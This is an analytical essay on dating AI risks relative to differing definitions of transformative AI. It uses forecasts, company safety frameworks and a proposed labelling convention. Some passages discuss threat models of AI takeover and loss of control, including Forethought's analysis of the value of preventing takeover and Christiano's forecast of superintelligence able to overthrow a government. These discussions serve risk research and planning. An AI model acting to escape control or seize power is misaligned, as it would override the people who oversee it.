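Real analysts do not know any of these dates. Suppose they have settled on one definition and think transformative AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2029, a 40% chance in 2033 and a 30% chance in 2045. They also expect a war over a disputed border, which has nothing to do with AI, in either 2030 or 2036. Both years are equally likely, no matter when transformative AI arrives.

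If the war breaks out in 2030, it comes before transformative AI unless AI arrives in 2029, so the chance that it comes first is 70%. If it breaks out in 2036, it comes first only if AI arrives in 2045, which has a 30% chance. The overall chance that the war comes first is therefore

0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5.

The analysts have narrowed the date of the war to two possible years, 2030 and 2036, but calling it "pre-transformation" would still be no better than tossing a coin. Giving the two years would be much more informative.

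Some risks might always come one year before the threshold. For example, rival governments might sabotage the leading AI project once they see that it is about to succeed. The sabotage would happen in 2028, 2032 or 2044. Its label would certainly be "pre-transformation", but its possible dates span sixteen years. Their probability-weighted average is about 2034, when the sabotage cannot happen under these assumptions. The narrower labels are less certain, with a 30% chance that the sabotage falls in the near period and a 70% chance that it falls in the mid period.

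News about when transformative AI will arrive affects the two risks in opposite ways. If the analysts learned that it would arrive in 2045, they could be sure the war would come first, but would know no more about which year the war would happen. They would learn the exact year of the sabotage, but its position relative to transformative AI would stay the same.

Stage labels therefore work best for risks that are causally tied to the event, and even a partial tie helps. If a pandemic is equally likely to follow the pattern of the sabotage or the war, the chance that it comes before transformative AI is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75%.

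The choice of reference event also matters. In the worked example, the group that seizes power in 2031 might use systems that automated research produced two years earlier. If the automation were delayed until 2034, the seizure would probably come later too, and "two years after automated AI research" would still describe it. There might be no such causal link between the seizure and tenfold growth, which comes fourteen years later. Similarly, the job loss is much more closely connected to AI that can do half of paid work than to either of the other thresholds.

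### How the stipulated dates compare with forecasts

Some forecasters expect automated AI research well before 2029, and many economists do not expect tenfold growth even by 2045, so the gap between the definitions could be wider than in the example.

Earlier in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said that superintelligence was most of a decade away. He has since moved to a much earlier forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026). He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. Automated research would then compress so much progress into one year that AI would match the best human experts in every field by 2030.

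AI's progress in mathematics was an important reason for the change. Patel recalls that AI could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, but by the autumn of 2026 it had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open problems. Patel argues that AI research may suit these systems even better, because AI companies mainly want methods that work, which persistent trial and error can find, whereas mathematicians want new concepts as well as proofs. The argument seems weaker for ideas that need long, expensive experiments than for those that researchers can test cheaply.

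The AI Futures Project has moved in the same direction. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They define this as roughly the point when a company would choose automated researchers alone over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. This definition is slightly easier to meet than full automation, because human researchers might still add something to the AI's work. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI that can automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

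These forecasts have changed quickly. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder, a milestone limited to software engineering, had moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. In August, Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, and was the most bullish member of the group. The November update relies heavily on METR's estimate of how much AI has sped up Anthropic's progress. Under the group's most aggressive earlier forecast, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance, and Lifland and colleagues could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong. That is a good reason to treat 2027 as uncertain. But these revisions are small compared with the sixteen years between the definitions in the worked example.

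If automated research arrived in 2027, the 2028 pathogen would fit two labels in the four-stage scheme. It would be near, because it falls before the end of 2028, and also post-transformation. There would be no mid period, and analysts would need a rule for choosing between the two labels.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait than Kokotajlo does. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees around a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo sees more than a 50% chance. They disagree mainly about whether AI could keep making rapid research progress with a fixed amount of computing power. Erdil thinks the evidence for this is too weak to give it much credence.

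Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. This is consistent with the stipulated date of 2033 for half of paid work, since AI would presumably be able to do half of the work before all of it. Patel's date of 2030 is ten years earlier than Erdil's partly because it is for AI as good as the best human experts, which could exist before there were enough robots or computers to automate everything.

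Paul Christiano's latest forecast is about a dangerous ability. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports that Christiano sees a one in three chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows AI development down. This forecast is the most relevant to the seizure of power, because such a system would make a seizure possible in the near period, years before the stipulated date of 2031. It would also arrive while world growth was still about 3%, an order of events that Kokotajlo had thought more likely than Christiano did.

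A forecast can match one of the stipulated dates by coincidence. In early 2026, the Metaculus forecast for AGI was about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues. That is also the year when AI can do half of paid work in the example, but the Metaculus question defines AGI by a particular set of tests, not by a share of work.

Forecasts of economic growth are much more conservative. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveys economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, highly accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected AI to advance substantially by 2030 but forecast US economic growth of only 2.5% a year. The Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title, adds that economists gave a 14% chance to a scenario of exceptionally rapid progress. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment*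 (2026) reports that even in that scenario, respondents predicted growth of only 3.5% a year by 2050. They also expected about 10 million fewer jobs by then, which suggests a slower loss of work than the one stipulated for 2035.

The economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas are very optimistic about AI's abilities but expect the economy to respond slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they consider growth above 10% in advanced economies extremely unlikely over the next 10 to 15 years, and regard 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline. They contrast this with predictions from people in the AI industry. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested 10% to 15% a year, which is below the 20% to 30% that Cotra's tenfold test requires. The writer Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested 30% or more, which would meet it. Moll and Imas make no claim about the more distant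 future, so they could accept the stipulated date of 2045.

The mid period therefore varies even more between these forecasts than it does in the worked example. In the table below, the near period still ends in 2028.

| Forecast | Event used as the threshold | Expected date | Length of the mid period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Probably 2027 | None |
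| Patel | AI matches the best experts in every field | By 2030 | Two years at most |
| Erdil | Full automation | 2040 (median) | About eleven years |
| Survey respondents, assuming rapid AI progress | Tenfold growth | Not by 2050, if US growth is 3.5% | More than twenty years |

The thresholds differ, so someone could accept both the top row and the bottom row without contradiction. *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy* (Pethokoukis, 2026) reports a spring survey in which about 80% of economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. They could be right even if an AI company had automated its research by then.

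### Same future, different advice

RAND has run exercises in which people's definitions of AGI influenced the advice they gave. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a scenario in which participants had to advise the US president. The participants first learned from intelligence reports that China had decided to spend $200 billion trying to achieve AGI within twelve months. Then a leading American AI company asked for government support because it had crossed a performance threshold that it said represented AGI.

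The participants' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first country to develop AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even though it would bypass the government's usual procedures. Sarma and colleagues describe the differences in advice as dramatic.

The exercises do not show how much of the difference came from the definitions, because nobody assigned definitions at random and the participants also disagreed about the dangers. Those who worried more about falling behind China favoured speeding up American AI or hindering China's, while those who emphasised safety were more willing to give up some of America's lead to reach an understanding with China. People who already wanted urgent action may also have preferred definitions that made AGI seem close.

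In the worked example, officials could face a similar decision when the company automates its research in 2029. An official who dates transformative AI by automated research would think the time to prepare was over, while one who dates it by growth would think sixteen years remained.

A label can also affect whether people consider an action worthwhile. Some people who plan around transformative AI value present actions only for their effects before the transition and on the transition itself, because they assume the world will change so much that any other effects will disappear. Consider a reform of courts and elections that would make the entrenched regime of 2040 less likely. If transformative AI is defined as tenfold growth, the regime comes before the transition, so preventing it counts. If it is defined as automated research, the regime comes eleven years after the transition, and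 on this view the reform matters only if it changes how the automation happens.

The definition of transformative AI doesn't imply that other effects must disappear. Many countries, religions and political systems survived the industrial revolution. People who had campaigned earlier for democracy or the abolition of slavery probably improved the world that followed, and not only by influencing how industrialisation took place. Knowing where the revolution would begin would still have helped them, because they could have concentrated on countries that were about to become powerful.

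A better argument for focusing on the transition is that transformative AI might soon lead to technology that locks in people's values or institutions. If that happened, a cause that had not succeeded by then might never get another chance. But lock-in could also come well after the transition, if it comes at all, and political institutions that survived the transition might affect what was locked in.

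Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) examines the related choice of whether people should focus on scenarios in which advanced AI arrives soon. It compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. The comparison is of leverage, meaning how much good a person could do if a scenario came true, and leaves aside how likely each scenario is.

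The usual argument for concentrating on early dates is that fewer people are preparing for them and that the risk of an AI takeover is higher. Forethought replies that later dates give people more time to gather money, train researchers and understand the problem. It also matters how good the future would be if people did prevent a takeover. The value of preventing one is

reduction in the chance of takeover × value of the future without a takeover.

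Two researchers estimated the second term by multiplying four probabilities: that power does not become extremely concentrated, that no other catastrophe ruins civilisation, that people with good enough values have power, and that society then avoids major mistakes in developing and combining those values. One of them gave these estimates.

| Automation of AI research | No extreme concentration of power | No other catastrophe | Good enough values | No later major mistakes | Product |
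|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 76% | 97% | 57% | 50% | 0.21 |
| 2035 | 80% | 96% | 65% | 55% | 0.27 |
| 2045 | 75% | 95% | 55% | 40% | 0.16 |

Forethought gives the last product as 0.14, but the four percentages multiply to 0.16. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75% but does not change the order of the scenarios. The other researcher's estimates were much lower, but 2035 still ranked first.

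The estimated value of the future is about 30% to 50% higher with automation in 2035 than in 2027. Reducing the chance of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as reducing it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. The main drawback of 2027 is a greater risk that a few people seize control, while the main drawback of 2045 is that authoritarian governments, especially China's, would probably have more influence.

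Forethought concludes that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start work on preventing a takeover immediately should probably focus on the early dates. Funders may do better to focus on dates closer to 2035, because new projects need time before they can spend large sums well. People who want to improve the future in ways other than preventing a takeover should tentatively focus on dates more than ten years away, when a takeover is less likely to undo their work. The numbers are very rough, and Forethought says that a slightly different model, or estimates made on another day, could easily have put short timelines first.

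How likely a scenario is can outweigh these differences in leverage. Suppose a researcher could reduce the chance of takeover by 1.2 percentage points in the 2027 scenario and by 1 point in the 2035 scenario. The later scenario still offers more leverage, because the future is worth at least 1.29 times as much in it, which more than offsets the smaller reduction. But if the researcher thinks the 2027 scenario is twice as likely, preparing for it does more good in expectation, by 2.4 to 1.29. The forecasts of November 2026 may be a reason to prioritise early dates even if Forethought is right about leverage.

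Anyone who uses this analysis also has to use its threshold. In the worked example, automated research arrives in 2029, so Forethought's advice for short timelines is the most relevant. An analyst who defined transformative AI by tenfold growth might see 2045 and follow the advice for long timelines instead. That could mean paying for outreach to secondary-school pupils, which Forethought considers much less valuable when automation is close. A pupil who was sixteen in 2027 would be only eighteen when the company automated its research, but thirty-four when growth took off, and could by then be an experienced researcher or official.

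## How can a risk be dated so that others can check the label?

In the worked example, three of the four disasters changed labels depending on whether "transformative AI" meant automated research, AI that can do half of paid work, or tenfold growth. Analysts can avoid this by dating risks relative to something more specific, or by keeping the broad term and defining it exactly. Several more specific reference points exist, and each suits some risks better than others.

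### Calendar years and nearcasts

Calendar years are the easiest reference point to check, but dating an AI risk by year requires a forecast of AI progress. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that there isn't enough evidence to determine precisely when AI will begin to transform the world. An analyst who accepts this might have to date the danger from AI-designed pathogens between 2028 and 2050, and readers could not tell how much of that range came from doubts about biology and how much from doubts about AI.

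Karnofsky suggested assuming a date for transformative AI. He found it hard to judge the seriousness of threats such as a world run by misaligned AI when the technology might be decades away. His method, which he calls "nearcasting", is to ask what people should do if transformative AI arrived in a world otherwise much like today's. *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed* summarises one of his nearcasts. In it, an imaginary company called Magma has good reason to think it can develop transformative AI within a year by training a model with human feedback on many tasks. Magma has between six months and two years to prepare safety measures before a rival is likely to catch up.

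A nearcast lets people plan around governments, companies and training methods they already know. In the four-stage scheme, it removes most or all of the mid period. But it is an assumption rather than a forecast. Advice written for Magma might be of little use if AI remade the economy first, as in Forethought's "turbocharged economy". A nearcast also goes out of date, because "today's world" means the world in the year it was written.

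### Dangerous capabilities

The leading AI companies already use reference points much narrower than transformative AI. Their safety policies describe abilities, such as helping people build biological weapons, that would make a model dangerous without stronger safeguards. The policies are version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July; version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026); and version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company was still applying in September 2026.

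OpenAI sets two thresholds for cyberattacks, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, a then-unreleased model, had reached this level. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra had reached it.

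The two announcements came 25 days apart, whereas the defensible dates for the industrial revolution span more than a century. An analyst would still have to choose which announcement marks the threshold. An attack on 20 August falls after the threshold if "cannot rule out" is enough, and before it if only a confirmed finding counts. A few words in the label could specify which standard applies.

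Capability thresholds suit cyberattacks because the danger comes largely from one kind of ability, which developers can test directly. An attacker with access to the model could use it at once, without waiting for companies to reorganise or laws to change. The threshold marks a sharp rise in the danger, but serious incidents can come earlier. When OpenAI made its August announcement, it was already dealing with a security incident that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but not Astra.

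These thresholds also leave room for judgement. OpenAI does not specify how many critical systems count as "many". Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Google DeepMind expects that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In February, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for AI research, but called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like".

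The wording of thresholds also changes. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. One clarified the research threshold, because readers could have taken "doubling the rate of progress" to mean doubling researchers' productivity, a much easier standard. Another revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. The label "after Anthropic's biological threshold" could therefore refer to different abilities if written in April than in June.

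### Slow social harms

OpenAI uses five criteria to choose which dangers to track most closely. There must be a plausible way for advanced AI to cause the harm, and a way to measure the relevant abilities. The harm must be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It must be something nobody could have done in the same way with the tools of 2021. People must also feel it immediately or have no feasible way to repair it.

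Permanent authoritarian rule meets some of these conditions, since it is plausible and by definition nobody can undo it. But a government could end free elections without killing thousands of people or damaging the economy. Governments also censored and spied on their citizens long before 2021, so AI may only make familiar methods cheaper and more thorough. The greatest difficulty is measurement, because entrenching a regime might take surveillance, propaganda, automated policing and a civil service that needs few people, and nobody can predict by testing a model whether soldiers, judges and voters will resist.

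A gradual loss of public trust fits even less well, because its effects are neither immediate nor clearly beyond repair. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company deals with persuasion outside the framework, partly by restricting political campaigning with its products and investigating misuse. Google DeepMind has what it calls an exploratory threshold for "harmful manipulation", which a model reaches if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. DeepMind expects this kind of harm to develop more slowly than others and thinks society can defend itself, so it recommends against security measures that would greatly hinder innovation.

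An analyst could date a propaganda risk by Google DeepMind's threshold for manipulation but would find no equivalent at OpenAI. Even a clear threshold might be of little use for dating the damage. If a model became manipulative enough to cross the threshold in 2027 and public debate deteriorated until 2045, nearly all the damage would be labelled "after the threshold".

### Computing power

Laws often take the amount of computation used to train a model as their reference point. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act applies to models above 10^26. Training computation gives earlier and more definite notice than any other reference point, because a developer can estimate the total before training begins. The EU requires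 developers to notify regulators within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the 10^25 threshold.

But developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. Anthropic explains its research threshold with an example in which algorithms become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10^25 operations to train in 2023 would take about 4 × 10^23 in 2026, a twenty-fifth of the EU's threshold. The new model would be as dangerous as the old one, but the presumption would not apply to it. Regulators can designate a model below the threshold or change the threshold, but then the date depends on an official decision as well as on a count of operations.

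Another drawback of the EU's threshold for dating future risks is that developers crossed it years ago. GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably above it. A much higher threshold, such as 10^29, would still lie ahead, but nobody knows what a model trained with that much computation could do. The companies treat computation as a legal matter. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it complies with the European and Californian rules, and described its capability framework as the foundation for managing the most serious risks.

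### Research automation and the point of no return

Automated AI research is a broader reference point than a single weapon or kind of attack, because faster research could bring many other dangerous abilities sooner. It also comes much earlier than most effects on the economy. But the three companies define it differently.

| Company | Faster research | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Progress is twice as fast as the baseline, observed or expected | AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five |
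| OpenAI | A new generation of models takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | A superhuman AI research scientist |
| Google DeepMind | Progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates" because of AI | AI could do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly the same cost |

Suppose the pace of AI progress doubled in 2027 and reached five times its earlier rate in 2030. A model theft in 2028 would come after Anthropic's threshold but before OpenAI's. Google DeepMind gives no number, so its threshold could come at either date or in between. Outsiders also depend on the companies for evidence, and under Anthropic's policy, expecting faster progress is enough to meet the threshold.

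The point of no return is the most useful of these dates for deciding when to act, but it is a poor common reference point because each risk has its own. "Before the point of no return" would mean one period for a pandemic and another for a coup, so an analyst could not use it to compare them. No one can observe a point of no return directly, either. An analyst can do better by choosing an event outside the risk, such as the arrival of a particular kind of AI, and placing the point of no return before or after it.

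### Reasons to keep the broad term

A narrower reference point can be used only if someone has thought of it. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* lists ways to lose control of the future before growth accelerates, and the list ends with "unknown unknowns" because Kokotajlo assumed he had missed some. The companies keep changing their lists of dangers. OpenAI has begun tracking self-improvement as a separate danger, and it lists nuclear and radiological weapons for further research.

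Suppose that in 2034 AI designs materials so cheap and strong that they remake energy, construction and war. It might do this without crossing any company's threshold for pathogens, cyberattacks or automated research. An analyst who used only those thresholds would have to label the new world "before" all of them. The term "transformative AI" would still apply, because it refers to the size of the change, whatever the cause.

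A broad term like transformative AI also lets people compare risks that have little in common, because each risk can be placed before or after it. If an analyst instead dates pandemics by a biological threshold and coups by a manipulation threshold, the two labels don't show which danger comes first.

This flexibility also makes the term hard to check. Without a test, people can argue indefinitely about whether the transformation has happened, though a test that is too narrow may miss a transformation that everyone can see. A reasonable compromise is to keep "transformative AI" as the general heading and attach a test to every label that uses it. If a transformation happens in a way the test does not cover, the analyst should admit that the test failed and replace it.

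### A convention for labels

The following convention is a new proposal, not an established standard. Someone labelling a risk should write down five things:

- the definition of the reference event, with its source and version, and who decides whether it has happened
- which moment counts: capability, deployment or transformation
- where it must occur: in one company, one country or the whole world
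- the assumed date or range, with a probability and the date of writing
- whether the label marks the risk's onset, peak or point of no return

The probability makes the range possible to check. If an analyst writes "2030 to 2040" without one and the event happens in 2041, the analyst can still say the range was close enough. If the analyst gives an 80% chance to each of twenty ranges, about sixteen of them should turn out to contain the event. If only eight do, the analyst was overconfident. Showing this takes a long record of forecasts rather than a single range.

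The four-stage scheme already allows optional notes on a label, such as an assumed year for transformative AI or a computation threshold. An assumed year helps by showing roughly how long the mid period lasts. But two analysts could both write "transformative AI in 2035" when one meant automated research and the other meant tenfold growth, and their labels would seem to match. A computation threshold identifies a kind of model but doesn't specify whether people have to use it or what has to change as a result. Neither note shows where the event must occur or whether the label dates the start of the harm, its peak or the last chance to prevent it. And because the notes are optional, an analyst who has never thought about the definition can leave them blank.

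### Two labels rewritten

Suppose an analyst has labelled biological risk "mid" and entrenched authoritarian rule "post-transformation". The table shows how both labels might look if rewritten on 1 January 2027. The dates and probabilities are illustrative.

| Part of the label | Biological risk | Entrenched authoritarian rule |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | An attack with a new pathogen, designed with AI, kills at least 10,000 people | A ruler or party uses AI to make its control of a country permanent |
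| Reference event | OpenAI announces that a model meets the Critical biological threshold in version 2 of its framework | Transformative AI, tested by whether the country's output grows by at least 20% a year for three years, in International Monetary Fund figures |
| Moment | Capability | Transformation |
| Place | OpenAI, including unreleased models | The country where the regime rules |
| Assumed date | 2027 to 2031 (80%) | 2035 to 2065 (60%) |
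| Position of the risk | Onset after the event | Point of no return before the event |

The biological label uses a capability threshold because the danger depends mostly on one kind of ability. OpenAI's Critical level requires a model that can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new biological threat, or that can carry out the whole process of making a biological threat without human help. Readers who need the old stages can still work them out from their own forecast of transformative AI. A reader who expects it in 2045 could place a 2032 attack in the mid period, while one who expects it in 2030 would place the same attack after the transformation.

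Another analyst could show that this label was wrong by finding an attack that came before the reference event. For example, terrorists might cause such a pandemic in 2028 with a weaker model, and OpenAI might not announce a model at the Critical level until 2030. The label would also be wrong if the terrorists had used a more advanced model stolen from Google DeepMind. In that case, such an attack might still require AI at about this level, and the mistake would be naming only one company. The analysts would also need to agree on who decides whether AI helped design the pathogen, perhaps a United Nations investigation.

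The label dates a possible attack relative to the threshold but doesn't give the chance that one will happen, so ten years without an attack would not prove the label wrong. Safeguards might have prevented one. An analyst who wants to predict an attack has to add a separate probability, such as a 5% chance within five years of the announcement.

Filling in the last row reverses the label for authoritarian rule. "Post-transformation" reasonably described the peak, when a permanent regime might do most of its harm. But if the regime has to secure its power before AI remakes the economy, the last chance to stop it also comes before then.

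No one can observe that a regime is permanent, so dating this risk requires a visible sign that the point of no return has passed. Rulers have often fallen because soldiers refused to fire on crowds. One possible sign is therefore that an authoritarian government has cut its army and police to half of their 2026 staff and given the work to AI. This sign is rough, but foreign governments and outside researchers could estimate the staff numbers.

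If the country's economy grew by 20% a year for three years while people still did most of the work of its army and police, the label would be wrong. If the sign appeared first but a popular uprising removed the regime a decade later, the order would match the label, but the sign would have been a poor one. The growth test might also fail. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of oil, so an analyst would have to exclude such booms. An authoritarian government might inflate its growth figures, so they are worth comparing with evidence it does not control, such as imports recorded by its trading partners.

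### When to revise a label

An analyst should revise a label when its reference event happens, when the event does not happen within the assumed range, or when new evidence makes a different order more likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments set observable triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI that can complete software projects lasting several weeks on its own. If AI reached that point much earlier than expected, the analyst who wrote the two labels might move the biological threshold to an earlier date but leave the growth event unchanged, since writing software faster would not by itself make a country's economy grow by 20% a year.

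Sarma and colleagues also warn that annual reviews will be too slow if transformative capabilities appear in the late 2020s. A review every few months seems sensible for labels tied to company announcements, but a label based on three years of national growth needs review much less often.

A label that relies on someone else's definition should also be reviewed when that definition changes. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would develop its framework further. If a new version replaces the Critical biological threshold, OpenAI may never report whether a model met the old one. The analyst could adopt the new threshold or ask outside experts to apply the old one, but should explain the choice. Switching definitions without saying so could change the order of events without any new evidence about pathogens.

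When an analyst changes a label, the old one should stay on record beside the new one, with the date of each. If an analyst wrote in 2027 that an attack would come after the threshold, but an attack came in 2028, before the threshold, replacing the label with "before" would make it accurate but hide the mistake. Keeping both labels lets readers see whether the analyst made the change before the attack or only afterwards.
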